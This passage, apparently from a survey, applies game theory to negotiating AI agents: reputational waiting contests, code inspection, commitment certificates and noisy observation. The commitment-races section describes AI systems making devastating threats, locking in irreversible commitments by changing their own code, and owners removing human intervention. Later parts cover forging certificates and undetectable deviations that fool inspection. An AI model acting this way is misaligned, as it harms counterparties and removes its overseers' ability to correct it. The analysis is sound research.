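Other owners know from the start that their agent can't retreat, but still choose its demand, as in Sanktjohanser's own model. That model allows many outcomes, but at every positive prior probability of stubbornness, if flexible and stubborn bargainers make different demands, the stubborn ones ask for less, because a stubborn bargainer gets nothing when it meets another stubborn one and their demands clash. In an early version of the work, Sanktjohanser also found that equally placed bargainers can all make the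 same demand only if they ask for half the dollar or all of it, and if they ask for all of it, they never agree. If everyone asked for 60 cents, the owner of a stubborn agent would gain by asking for 40, just as in Abreu and Sethi's populations.

### A demand that rises with the delay

These predictions assume that each side can work out how the other will behave. *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality* (Wolitzky, 2012) derives the share that A can guarantee itself without that knowledge. A announces a path of demands for the whole negotiation, and B, who is certainly uncommitted, believes with probability at least z that A is committed to it. A needs to know only that B holds this belief and will respond sensibly to its own beliefs. A can then guarantee itself a share of 1/(1 − ln z), which is 18 cents of each dollar when z is 1%, 30 cents when it is 10% and 59 cents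 when it is 50%.

To secure the 30 cents, A demands 30 cents today and raises the demand each day by just enough to make up for the delay, so that whenever B accepts, A receives the equivalent of 30 cents today. At a discount rate of 0.1 per day, the demand reaches 50 cents on day five, 82 cents on day ten and the whole dollar on day twelve.

A still has to make sure that B accepts before the demand reaches the whole dollar, when B would have nothing left to gain. B will hold out longest if it believes that an uncommitted A may surrender the entire dollar at any moment, at a rate that makes refusing only just worthwhile. If the current demand is γ and grows at the rate r, that rate of surrender is r/γ. Each day without a surrender raises B's estimate that A is committed. If the demand starts at u, B becomes certain after

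T = −ln(1 + u·ln z)/r,

and the demand reaches the whole dollar after −ln(u)/r. B's certainty comes first as long as u is below 1/(1 − ln z), which is where the guarantee comes from.

A fixed demand of 30 cents would not guarantee 30 cents, because B might sensibly wait almost ten days to accept it, and by then it would be worth only 11. A demand that rose faster would reach the whole dollar before B was convinced, and the negotiation could end in impasse. The best fixed demand guarantees A only 12 cents at a prior of 10% and 26 cents at a prior of 50%. Wolitzky finds demands similar to the rising one in practice. Most US states add interest to damages for the time before judgment, and unions sometimes ask for pay for days spent on strike. A program could follow such a schedule exactly, but its owner would have to announce it at the start and give B some reason to believe it.

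A's guarantee shrinks when B may be committed too. A committed B might demand everything and leave A with nothing, so A must multiply its guarantee by 1 − z_B. When both agents have the same prior, this leaves 27 cents at 10%, 30 cents at 50% and 9 cents at 90%. The guarantee peaks at about 32 cents when roughly a third of agents are committed. Beyond that point, A loses more from B's possible commitment than it gains from its own.

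### Two copies of the same model

All these calculations treat the agents' types as independent, which they may not be if both owners bought the same product and left its default settings alone. Let ρ be the correlation between the two types, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match. The probability that both agents are inflexible is then

z² + ρz(1 − z).

If each agent has a 20% prior probability of being inflexible and the correlation between the two agents' types is 0.5, the probability that both are inflexible is 12%, compared with 4% for independent types. Inflexible agents meet each other three times as often, even though their share of the market has not changed.

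If the agents know about the correlation, a flexible A puts the chance that B is inflexible at only z(1 − ρ), or 10%, so it needs more convincing. For equally matched agents with demands of 60 cents, the longest wait before a deal rises from 8 days to 11.5. A flexible agent still expects 40 cents. An inflexible agent now has a 60% chance of facing another inflexible agent, and its expected payoff falls from 36 cents to 17. The total loss rises from 21 cents to 29, of which 12 come from impasse.

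If the two agents' types were perfectly correlated, a flexible agent would know that its opponent was flexible too. Neither could pretend to be inflexible, so they could split the dollar without delay. But the 20% of pairs in which both agents were inflexible would never agree.

How strongly real agents are correlated is an open question. Two owners who write their own detailed instructions could get very different behaviour from the same model. But if a supplier shipped the same default minimum price to all its customers, the correlation would be much closer to 1.

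### One program in several negotiations

Copies of one agent may also work for the same owner in several negotiations at once. If the copies are either all inflexible or all flexible, and the counterparties can tell each other how their negotiations went, conceding to one counterparty means conceding to all of them, as in Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's model.

Suppose a buyer's agent negotiates with each of two suppliers over a separate dollar, and everyone demands 60 cents. The prior probability of being inflexible is 50% for the strong supplier, 20% for the buyer and 10% for the weak supplier.

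In separate negotiations, the buyer would concede to the strong supplier at the start with probability 60%, and the weak supplier would concede to the buyer with probability 50%. When the negotiations are linked, the strong supplier can wait. Holding out now costs the buyer 8 cents a day, because it delays the 80 cents the buyer could get by conceding to both suppliers. During this period only the weak supplier might concede, which would gain the buyer 20 cents. To keep the buyer willing to wait, the weak supplier must therefore concede at a rate of 40% a day, twice the usual rate.

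This has an awkward consequence for the buyer. Because the weak supplier is supposed to be conceding so quickly, its reputation grows twice as fast as the buyer's if it doesn't. Both have to reach the strong supplier's 50% at the same moment. The weak supplier would get there in 4.0 days and the buyer in 4.6, so the buyer has to make up the difference by conceding to both suppliers at the start with probability 11%. A flexible bargainer in each position expects, in cents:

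| | Separate negotiations | Linked negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer, from both deals | 90 | 80 |
| Strong supplier | 52 | 46 |
| Weak supplier | 40 | 42 |

The buyer loses the entire advantage its better reputation would have given it over the weak supplier. The weak supplier gains more when the strong supplier's contract is worth more. If that contract were worth ten dollars, the buyer would concede to both suppliers at the start with probability 54%, and the weak supplier could expect 51 cents from its own one-dollar contract.

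The buyer loses in this way only when its reputation lies between those of its opponents. If it is the most likely of the three to be inflexible, linking the negotiations changes nothing. If it is the least likely, its total stays the same, though the strong supplier loses and the weak one gains. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser show that the buyer's loss persists as all three priors shrink in proportion, so high priors are not the cause.

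Holding the negotiations one after the other does not solve the problem, and it can hurt the buyer even when all three bargainers start with the same reputation. Keeping secret who conceded does not help either. An inflexible agent never gives in, so news of any settlement makes the buyer look more flexible to the remaining supplier, and the buyer again loses even from an equal start. To avoid this, a company would have to hide that it had settled at all, which is hard with thousands of suppliers.

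Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's simulation with three opponents gives a similar result, but nobody has solved the model for as many opponents as a software agent could handle. The company could also remove the link by deciding separately for each copy whether it may concede. One copy's concession would then reveal nothing about the others, and in the example the buyer would recover its 10 cents. But the suppliers would have to believe that the copies differed, which they could not confirm without some way to inspect them.

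## What changes when everyone can see who is committed?

A flexible A could gain 18 cents by looking inflexible only because B could not check. An AI agent's source code determines its behaviour, as *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) points out, so another party could sometimes predict that behaviour by reading the code or running a copy of the agent. Suppose every agent can always make this prediction before responding. Suppose also that commitments are unconditional, so a committed agent, meaning an inflexible one whose demand others can verify, asks every agent it meets for the same share.

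### The end of the waiting contest

B now has nothing to learn by waiting. If it sees that A is committed to 60 cents, it immediately accepts the remaining 40. If it sees that A is flexible, it can ignore A's claim that 60 is final. Two flexible agents can't pretend to be committed, so if they are equally patient and respond equally fast, they should split the dollar evenly, as in Rubinstein's model. Two agents that are each committed to getting 60 cents find out immediately that no deal is possible. They lose the dollar, but each can go straight to its outside option.

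Perfect inspection therefore eliminates the losses from delay but not those from impasse. When types are hidden, an owner's best choice is a flexible agent that looks hard-coded. Under perfect inspection, a flexible agent can't pass as hard-coded, so an owner who wants the benefits of commitment has to accept the risk of impasse.

Evolutionary models support Schelling's point that a hidden commitment gains nothing. *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* shows that a tough bargainer can earn more when its opponent observes the toughness and adjusts to it. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003) shows that evolution eliminates all tough behaviour in the ultimatum game if the proposer cannot directly observe that the responder is committed to rejecting low offers.

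### How many agents will commit?

Imagine a large population of agents that meet at random, each pair bargaining over one dollar. A share p of them is committed to a demand α of more than half, and the rest are flexible. A committed agent gets α from a flexible one and nothing from another committed one, so it expects

α(1 − p).

A flexible agent gets 1 − α from a committed one and half the dollar from another flexible one, so it expects

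p(1 − α) + (1 − p)/2.

The two are equal when

p = 2α − 1.

The population should settle at a committed share of p = 2α − 1. If the share is lower, commitment earns more than flexibility, and other owners will adopt it. If the share is higher, owners do better to switch back. At this share, two committed agents meet with probability p², and everyone earns 2α(1 − α) on average.

| Demand α | Gain from committing, against a flexible agent | Loss from committing, against a committed agent | Committed share | Meetings that end in impasse | Average payoff |
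|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 cents | 40 cents | 20% | 4% | 48 cents |
| 0.8 | 30 cents | 20 cents | 60% | 36% | 32 cents |
| 0.9 | 40 cents | 10 cents | 80% | 64% | 18 cents |

The second and third columns show why more agents commit when the demand is larger. An agent committed to 60 cents gets only 10 more from a flexible opponent than the even split it would have had by being flexible. When it meets another committed agent, it loses the 40 that a flexible agent would have got. It needs to meet four flexible agents for every committed one to break even. With a demand of 90 cents, the gain is 40 and the loss is only 10, because a flexible agent gets just 10 from a committed opponent. Commitment then earns more than flexibility until four in five agents have adopted it, when nearly two-thirds of meetings fail.

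The 60-cent and 90-cent rows match the earlier figures for greedy and modest agents. A flexible agent that can see a demand of 90 acts like a modest agent that wanted 10. But a modest agent blocks a newcomer with a larger demand, whereas a flexible agent accepts whatever is left. If the population has settled on demands of 60, a newcomer committed to 90 collects 90 cents from the 80% of agents who are flexible, so it averages 72 cents while everyone else earns 48. Other owners would presumably copy it, and nothing in this simple game stops the same thing from happening again at 95.

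If demands stay fixed, agents still earn more when their types are visible. With demands of 60 cents, equally matched agents average 48 cents when types are visible and at most 1 − α, or 40 cents, when types are hidden. But if visibility encourages owners to raise their demands from 60 to 80 cents, the average falls to 32 cents and everyone is worse off than before.

These figures also assume that all agents come from one pool. Suppose instead that buyers negotiate only with sellers, that committed agents demand 60 cents, and that 25% of sellers and 15% of buyers are committed. Buyers do better with flexible agents because the share of committed sellers is above the break-even point of 20%. Sellers do better by committing, since the share of committed buyers is below it. The gap widens until every seller is committed and every buyer is flexible. Every negotiation then succeeds, and sellers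 get 60 cents to the buyers' 40 because slightly more sellers than buyers were committed at the start.

### Agents committed to an even split

Commitment can also protect agents from greedy demands. Ellingsen (1997), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, studied a population in which agents recognise each other's strategies and obstinate agents may insist on any share. When both sides know how much there is to divide, evolution leads to an equal split, which obstinate agents secure. Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, explain that the population is stable only if most agents insist on exactly half and the rest are flexible. A newcomer that demands almost everything succeeds only against the flexible minority, so it earns less than half on average.

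This arrangement is weak because nothing maintains the majority. When no greedy agents are present, flexible agents and agents committed to half both earn 50 cents, so their proportions can drift. Dawid and Dermietzel simulated 100 agents that could demand any multiple of a tenth or respond flexibly. The agents occasionally copied successful strategies, and one choice in a hundred was random. Without the flexible strategy, the population quickly settled on equal splits and stayed there.

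When agents could see who was committed, one typical run kept to equal splits for more than 20,000 rounds while flexible agents became common. Then a few agents appeared that demanded the entire dollar. They did so well against the flexible agents that they soon took over. With nobody left to exploit, their average payoffs fell close to zero, and equal splits did not return for almost 10,000 rounds. Ellingsen had summarized the underlying problem as "flexibility attracts greediness" in a 1995 version of the theory.

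How long such breakdowns last depends on how owners learn. In one set of Dawid and Dermietzel's simulations, agents that copied the best of five others earned 30 cents on average, while agents that copied the best of all 100 earned 46, because the population escaped bad periods sooner. A market where companies can compare many negotiators' results might also recover faster, although the simulated agents change strategy only by imitation and don't think ahead.

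People seem to choose the protective kind of commitment. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 students play the ultimatum game in pairs, with 12 euros to split. Without a deal, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first commit, visibly and irrevocably, to rejecting any offer below a chosen amount. A purely selfish responder should have committed to 10 euros, which would leave the proposer with the same 2 euros as a refusal, but nobody did. Responders who could commit asked for 6.4 euros on average, and the most common choice was 6.

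In another version, both students committed at the same time. This should have been riskier, but responders kept even closer to the equal split. By the late rounds, almost every pair reached a deal in both versions, while the ordinary game without commitments still had many refusals. Chlaß and Miettinen think the students wanted to return fair treatment and leave each other similar opportunities. A company that decides what its negotiating software demands may care about neither, so the result is weaker evidence about AI negotiators than about people.

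### What an agent reveals by showing nothing

If committed agents can prove their commitments, that is nearly enough to achieve the effect of perfect inspection, which would require every agent to open its code to every other. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) traces the reason to work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. When one party can prove what it knows and the other draws conclusions from anything left out, the first party ends up disclosing everything.

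Suppose A can prove a commitment at no cost, and B knows this. If A is committed to 60 cents and shows the proof, B gives in immediately. If A hides it, B may think A is flexible and hold out for an even split, which A cannot accept. A therefore does better by showing the proof. The same is true of any commitment to more than half, so when A shows nothing, B can conclude that A has no such commitment. B then treats A as flexible without seeing its code, and A cannot restore the doubt by saying its instructions are confidential.

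An agent committed to less than half is an exception, because it does better if it appears flexible. If A is committed to only 40 cents and shows this, a flexible B keeps 60. If A hides this, B will probably propose 50, and A can accept.

The inference also depends on conditions that real platforms may not meet. According to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), disclosure is incomplete when proof is costly or when the other side can't tell whether a silent party has anything to disclose. But *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), which models managers who decide what to tell investors, finds that full disclosure remains possible unless the cost would leave some managers worse off than if the market assumed the worst about them. Likewise, an agent committed to 60 cents should be willing to spend a few cents on proof, given how much it could lose if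 B mistook it for a flexible agent.

The second condition is harder to satisfy today. If B does not know whether A's platform can issue such proofs, B cannot tell a hard-coded A that is unable to prove its commitment from a flexible A. B then learns little from A's silence and must go back to estimating the prior probability that A is hard-coded. Widespread use of a verification standard would change this even for owners who never adopted it, because others would start to read their silence as flexibility.

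### The race to commit first

So far each agent has started out either committed or flexible. If agents can choose when to commit, the one that commits first has the advantage. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this could push very capable AI systems into rash and irreversible commitments.

The argument concerns agents that choose only by the future consequences of their actions, ignoring how they came to face their options. Such an agent will give in to a credible threat if giving in costs less than resisting. It will also make a threat if it expects the other side to give in. Kokotajlo accepts that reputation usually restrains both tendencies, since a child who surrenders his lunch money today invites more bullying tomorrow. But this restraint fails when the stakes are high enough or reputation matters little.

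Suppose A and B are both agents of this kind. If A commits to 90 cents and B learns of it while still free to choose, B takes 10. B would have done better to commit before it learned anything about A. The same is true of A, so each has an incentive to commit first. Similarly, in the game of chicken, a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, provided that the other driver can still steer.

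Which agent counts as first depends on what each knows about the other when it chooses, not on which acts earlier. Suppose B runs a copy of A on Monday and finds that A will commit to 90 on Tuesday. B is already in the weaker position, although A has not yet done anything. Predicting an opponent is normally an advantage, but here B would have been better off without the prediction.

An agent therefore has a reason to commit while it still knows little about the others. It also has a reason to wait, because it might think of a better commitment. Kokotajlo expects agents to weigh these reasons and still commit much sooner than would be best for them collectively. If two agents commit before learning about each other, their demands may well be incompatible, and neither can retreat by the time they inspect each other.

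The population table also applies when A and B must each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to commit to 90 cents or stay flexible. If neither has a reason to expect the other to back down, the balanced strategy is to commit with probability 80%, and they reach an impasse 64% of the time. Inspection is still perfect, but it happens only after both have chosen, which is too late to help. In an earlier model that Chlaß and Miettinen describe, agents can also wait, and attempts to commit sometimes fail. In the only equilibrium, both sides try to commit to taking the whole amount. If each attempt succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the other, 81% of negotiations would end in impasse.

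Such a clash can happen even when neither side is greedy. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems each resolve to punish anybody who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

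The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both split an ordinary dollar evenly. If B has no use for more than 50 cents, the Nash solution is still an even split, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives A about 67 cents and B about 33, because the most A could gain is 100 cents and the most B could gain is 50. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B to the Nash solution, their demands add up to $1.17, and each demand is unfair by the other side's rule.

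One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that an AI system could adopt a devastating commitment just by changing its code, and could prove it more easily than a person can. It might also be harder to retaliate against and have less reason to protect its reputation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives owners a reason to delegate more to their agents. In commercial bargaining, a company in such a race would gain by giving up its right to change its negotiator's instructions. Kokotajlo labelled the argument "weakly held" and was not certain the problem is big.

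### Refusing to reward a commitment

The argument assumes that B will yield once A has committed. B could instead adopt a policy of not rewarding commitments that A made in order to exploit it. Suppose B accepts a demand of 60 cents with a probability just below five in six. A then expects slightly less than 50 cents, so it would have done better to ask for half. For any demand for a share α above half, B can get the same result by accepting with a probability just below 1/(2α), which is about 56% for a demand of 90 cents.

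If A foresees this policy, it asks for half and B never has to refuse. If A does not foresee it and demands 60 cents, B gets about 33 cents on average instead of the 40 it would get by accepting. The policy also limits the damage from honest disagreements about fairness. In the example above, B would refuse A's demand for 67 cents about a quarter of the time, whereas two fixed demands would always clash.

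B's policy of refusal works only if it influences what A commits to. A may have committed without considering B, or because it expected most of its opponents to yield. A could also decide in advance to ignore such policies, for the same reason B adopted one, to avoid losing bargaining power. Agents could write refusal into programs that others can read, but two such programs still need compatible standards for what deserves punishment.

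The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues instead that agents need not rush to commit. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) An agent loses its freedom only when it looks at what the other has committed to, so it can think for as long as it likes, commit, and then look. If both sides do this, neither can exploit the other by committing first, and each has a reason to choose a demand that will probably be compatible with the other's.

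The post also proposes a way to limit the loss from small errors. Each agent claims a share and destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%. It then destroys another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of its target. If both aim for 51%, they first take 50% each and cut each other back to 49%. Each is now two points short, so they cut each other by another point, then half a point, and so on until both have 47%. They lose 6 cents of a dollar over demands that overlapped by 2 cents, whereas two rigid demands for 51 cents would have lost them the whole dollar. The extra punishment is meant to deter greed. Without it, an agent could claim 70%, keep 49% if the other side objected, and get the full 70% if the other side asked for only 30%.

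The post's author had doubts within days. On 13 April the author noted that an agent might accidentally predict its opponent while thinking about what to commit to, but still gave the solution a 75% chance of working. On 16 April the author reported a potentially fatal flaw involving a "rock with an ultimatum", the post's term for an agent that has made itself so rigid that negotiating with it is pointless.

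Suppose B refuses all unfair demands except those from any rock that became one before it could have known of the exception. B gains whenever it meets such a rock, because a small share is better than nothing. The exception also can't encourage anyone to become a rock, since it excludes everyone who knew about it. B therefore seems to have no reason to reject it. But if agents like B adopt it, those who commit without considering how others will respond end up winning, and the race may start again. The author still thought the graduated punishments would keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

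A commenter on the post replied that refusal punishes the earlier decision to become a rock, so it doesn't matter that the rock can't respond. If many rocks were once unfair bargainers who had hidden their origins, others would suspect all rocks and refuse them, and the trick would stop working. The author conceded that this might better explain why races could end fairly, but remained unsure that they do. DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* takes a similar position on conflict between advanced AI systems in general, arguing that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophe but that people are too confident in the usual arguments for expecting this.

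The commenter's reply is stronger for commercial negotiators than for two superintelligences that meet once. A hard-coded program can't learn from a refusal, but its owner can, and will probably lower the demand if enough deals fail. However, a flexible agent that refuses a 60-cent demand loses the remaining 40 cents, while most of the benefit goes to other agents that meet the same owner later, so each flexible agent's owner would prefer that somebody else's agent refuse.

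## What if inspection is partial or a commitment can be faked?

Under perfect inspection, B could accept 40 cents at once from an agent that could not take less than 60, and ignore any agent that only claimed it couldn't. In practice, somebody may forge the proof of commitment or B may misread it, and even a genuine proof may cover only part of what determines A's behaviour.

### How reliable must a certificate be?

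Suppose A shows a certificate that it is committed to a demand α, and B, which is flexible, believes this with probability q. If B yields, it gets 1 − α. If it refuses and A really is committed, B gets nothing. If A is bluffing, assume for now that the refusal exposes it and that it gives in without delay, leaving B with α. B should therefore yield only if

1 − α ≥ (1 − q)α, or q ≥ (2α − 1)/α.

B will yield to a demand for 60 cents only if it thinks A is at least one-third likely to be committed. For a demand of 80 cents, the threshold rises to three-quarters, because yielding brings B only 20 cents and calling a bluff brings 80.

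Now let z be the share of agents that are truly committed, all of which hold certificates, and let f be the share of uncommitted agents that hold false ones. By Bayes' rule, q = z/(z + (1 − z)f), so B should yield as long as

f ≤ z(1 − α) / ((1 − z)(2α − 1)).

If 10% of agents are truly committed, the limits are:

| Demand α | Belief B needs before yielding | Most uncommitted agents that may hold false certificates | Gain from a successful bluff |
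|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 33% | 22% | 10 cents |
| 0.7 | 57% | 8% | 20 cents |
| 0.8 | 75% | 3.7% | 30 cents |
| 0.9 | 89% | 1.4% | 40 cents |

A certification scheme that works well for modest demands may therefore be useless for greedy ones, where an agent has the most to gain from faking a commitment. The last column compares what a successful bluffer gets with the even split an openly flexible agent would get.

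These limits depend on what happens to an exposed bluffer. If it falls back to an even split, B should yield to a demand for 60 cents when it sees at least a 20% chance that A is committed, and should still yield if up to 44% of uncommitted agents hold false certificates. If exposing a bluffer takes more than about four days at a discount rate of 0.1 per day, B should yield even if it is sure that A is bluffing, because 60 cents after that delay is worth less than 40 cents today.

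The share of false certificates will also depend on how B behaves. If forgery is free, every flexible agent will forge when B always yields, but forging only gets an agent exposed when B never does. In equilibrium, B yields half the time, because a bluffer demanding 60 cents then gets 60 or 40 with equal probability and averages the same 50 it could have had honestly. A truly committed agent gets 60 cents half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 30, so its owner would have done better with a flexible agent. The same is true for any demand α, because half of α is always less than half the dollar.

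Forgery is unprofitable when it costs more than the gain in the last column. A certificate for a 60-cent demand would be safe if each forgery cost more than 10 cents. But if one stolen signing key worked in a thousand such negotiations, a forger could pay up to $100 for it without losing money.

### When the other side may misread the commitment

Now suppose that nobody forges anything, but B's inspection is occasionally wrong. Bagwell (1995) concluded in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise of this kind eliminates the advantage of committing first.

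In the dollar example, suppose A privately decides whether to spend one cent to lock its demand at 60 cents. B then gets a reading, "locked" or "unlocked", that is correct 99% of the time. If B holds out against an unlocked A, they split the dollar evenly.

Suppose B is certain that A has locked its demand. If the inspection reads "unlocked", B will assume the reading is wrong and yield anyway. But if B yields whatever the reading, A has no reason to spend the cent on locking, so it won't, and B's certainty was mistaken. If neither side can randomise, then in the only equilibrium A leaves its demand unlocked, B ignores the readings, and each gets 50 cents. This holds even if the inspection is 99.9999% accurate.

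The argument works only if A would prefer to be unlocked once B's response is fixed. In examples like Bagwell's, a leading firm would rather produce less than it has committed to if its rival's output were fixed. In bargaining, A has this preference only if locking costs something, even a cent. If locking were free, A would lose nothing by doing it, and the equilibrium with commitment would survive.

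Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding random choices. If players can randomize and the noise is small, his game always has another equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation. In the dollar example, A locks its demand 96% of the time. B always yields after a "locked" reading. After an "unlocked" reading, A still has a one-in-five chance of being locked, so yielding and holding out are equally good for B, which yields 89% of the time. A averages 58.9 cents, compared with 59 under perfect inspection.

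This equilibrium exists only if the readings are accurate enough, which means at least 87% accurate in the dollar example. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) computed every equilibrium of Bagwell's example and found that a high rate of commitment requires at least 75% accuracy. For games with more players, *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) showed that, except for special payoffs, at least one of the outcomes under perfect observation survives a little noise.

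Both equilibria exist, so theory alone does not settle which one people would reach. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with 120 economics students who played a market version of the game for five rounds, with a new partner each time. When 1% of signals were wrong, 13 of the 20 leaders committed in the first round and 19 in the last. When 10% were wrong, the number rose from 7 to 14. Bagwell's prediction looked plausible for beginners facing a lot of noise, but they moved away from it with experience. An owner with a new kind of negotiating agent might likewise find that others ignore its commitments at first.

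A small cost of inspecting a commitment may do more harm than a small chance of error in the inspection. *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) finds that if the follower must pay even a little to observe the leader's action, both sides' payoffs are the same as if the action were hidden. If B expects A to be locked, B has no reason to pay for an inspection, and A has no reason to lock a demand that B won't inspect. Commitment regains value if players are less than fully rational. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds that it also regains its full value, in an equilibrium with random choices, when the follower can choose how precise a signal to buy. Still, an owner who wants others to respect a commitment would do well to make inspection free or have the platform do it automatically.

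### Agents that hold firm for a while

A certificate may be genuine and correctly read but show only what A demands today, not whether A will still refuse 55 cents next week.

Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, avoided this problem by assuming that each inflexible type truthfully announces its entire plan at the start. Fanning and Wolitzky call such types "transparent". The bargainers in this model also affect each other while they negotiate, like two countries that set their own pollution policies until they sign a treaty. Inflexible types can follow complicated plans, such as raising their demands over time or punishing the other side's offers. Flexible bargainers also make announcements but need not keep to them, so each side knows that the other is either flexible or exactly the type it announced.

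With this assumption, Abreu and Pearce obtained a single prediction as inflexible types become rare, which is that each side gets its share under a rule John Nash proposed in 1953. Under that rule, the two sides first choose how they will treat each other if there is no deal, then use the Nash bargaining solution to split the gains over that no-deal outcome. A flexible bargainer can secure almost this share by imitating an inflexible type that always demands it and carries out the corresponding threat until there is a deal. If nothing happens before a deal and both sides are equally patient, as in the dollar example, the rule gives each side half.

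Wolitzky (2011), in *Indeterminacy of Reputation Effects in Repeated Games with Contracts*, showed how much depends on those truthful announcements. He added soft types, which make the same demand as the tough ones but give in at a random later time. Suppose tough agents always demand 50 cents, and there are nine soft agents for every tough one. The soft agents accept whatever B offers, even nothing, at a rate such that the inflexible agents, tough and soft combined, give in at 10% a day.

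B can take 50 cents now or hold out for the whole dollar. At a discount rate of 0.1, waiting costs B 5 cents a day in interest, which is exactly what a 10% daily chance of gaining another 50 cents is worth. B is therefore willing to wait until it is sure that only tough agents remain, which takes ln(10)/0.1, or 23 days. Fifty cents received then is worth 5 cents now. A flexible A that imitated a tough agent would have to wait the same 23 days, so it would rather admit that it is flexible and accept any immediate deal that gives it more than 5 cents. The same holds for B, so any split between 5 and 95 cents can be an equilibrium, and the model no longer predicts an even split.

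The prediction still fails when both sides are more patient. If they discount the future half as much, B waits twice as long and A again ends up with 5 cents. But Wolitzky's result holds only if soft agents are common relative to tough ones. For the range to extend from 1 to 99 cents, soft agents would have to outnumber tough ones by 49 to 1.

Wolitzky lets flexible bargainers prove that they are flexible, mainly for convenience. He adds that his analysis still works if inflexible types can prove what they are, because no flexible bargainer can imitate an agent that has done so. This suggests that a useful certificate must cover A's whole plan, including any expiry date, so that A cannot be a flexible agent posing as an inflexible one. If the certificate covers only the current demand, B has to guess how many agents with that demand will soften later. Fanning and Wolitzky note that transparency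 makes no difference if every inflexible type keeps its demand constant, since its opening move then reveals its whole strategy. A fixed threshold in ordinary software would meet that condition, as long as nobody can edit it.

### When better evidence makes things worse

When both agents may be inflexible, some evidence about A is not necessarily better than none. Basak (2024), in *Social Value of Public Information in Bargaining*, studies whether better public information about one side reduces losses from delay and impasse. He calls a bargainer strong or weak according to its position in the waiting contest. Unless the information can reverse those positions, learning more about the weak side has no effect, and learning more about the strong side does harm.

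The formulas for the waiting contest show why. In the earlier case, both agents demand 60 cents, and the prior probability of being inflexible is 50% for A and 5% for B. B, the weak side, concedes at the start with probability 1 − z_B/z_A, or 90%. A public report could change one of these priors before bargaining begins.

| What the report reveals | Average chance that B concedes at the start | Total loss |
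|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 3.4 cents |
| B's probability is 1% or 9%, equally likely | 90% | 3.4 cents |
| A's probability is 20% or 80%, equally likely | 84% | 4.7 cents |

The report about B leaves B's average chance of conceding immediately unchanged, because that chance falls linearly as the probability that B is rigid rises. The report about A lowers the average. Raising the probability that A is rigid from 50% to 80% increases B's chance of conceding immediately only from 90% to 94%, while lowering it to 20% cuts that chance to 75%. A rating that marks some agents as "probably rigid" and others as "probably not" could therefore lengthen negotiations on average.

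A fully reliable report about either agent would cut the loss to 2.5 cents, because it would end all waiting and the only remaining loss would come from the 2.5% of pairs in which both are inflexible. Such a report can also reverse the agents' positions, since a flexible A gives in at once if the report proves that B is inflexible. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a similar result from an earlier paper by Basak, in which bargainers privately know the lowest share they would accept. In that paper, fully informative signals bring immediate agreement, but partly informative ones may reduce efficiency.

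Another remedy is to let a bargainer demand a ruling. *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2023) models two sides, each of which is either justified in its demand and never gives in, or unjustified and only pretending. One side, A, can issue an ultimatum, after which B must either yield or pay to go before a court that can see who is justified. If A is justified, it needs time to gather evidence and issues the ultimatum as soon as it has done so. If A is unjustified, it can bluff with an ultimatum at any moment, but it loses in court to a justified B. For AI negotiators, the court could be a platform that inspects both programs on request.

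This right can hurt the side that holds it, because each day without an ultimatum is evidence that A has nothing to show. Bluffing can offset this, and Ekmekci and Zhang find that an unjustified A may gain from the right if its initial reputation is neither very high nor very low. But when justified agents are rare, the right always weakens A. If A's chances to issue an ultimatum arrive at a rate higher than its discount rate, A gets the share it would get if its discount rate equaled that arrival rate. For example, two agents that each discount at 0.1 per day would normally split the dollar evenly. If a justified A could produce its evidence at a rate of 0.3 per day, A's share would fall to 0.1/(0.3 + 0.1), or 25 cents.

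Software could produce proof in seconds, so B would take A's silence as strong evidence that A is flexible. B, who has no right to force a ruling, could still pretend to be inflexible. A flexible agent may therefore do worse on a platform that can certify commitments if its opponent's platform cannot. Giving both sides the right does not necessarily help. In an earlier version of the paper, Ekmekci and Zhang (2021) found that when both can force rulings often enough, there may be equilibria in which neither builds a reputation and the negotiation never ends.

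### What inspection has to reveal

How much information B receives matters less than whether it restricts what A can do. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, formalize this for programs that can see part of each other. Each owner submits a program, and a "transparency map" determines what the opponent learns about it, expressed as a probability for each program it might be. At one extreme, the map reveals the exact program. At the other, it gives the opponent the same belief whatever the owner submits, and so reveals nothing.

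In between, the outcome depends on whether an owner has what Duclaux and colleagues call undetectable deviations. An owner has them if, for any program it is supposed to submit and anything that program will learn about the opponent, it could substitute another that looks identical to the opponent but takes any action the owner likes. If both owners can do this, the pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the game without inspection, because an opponent cannot reward or punish a change in behaviour that it cannot see.

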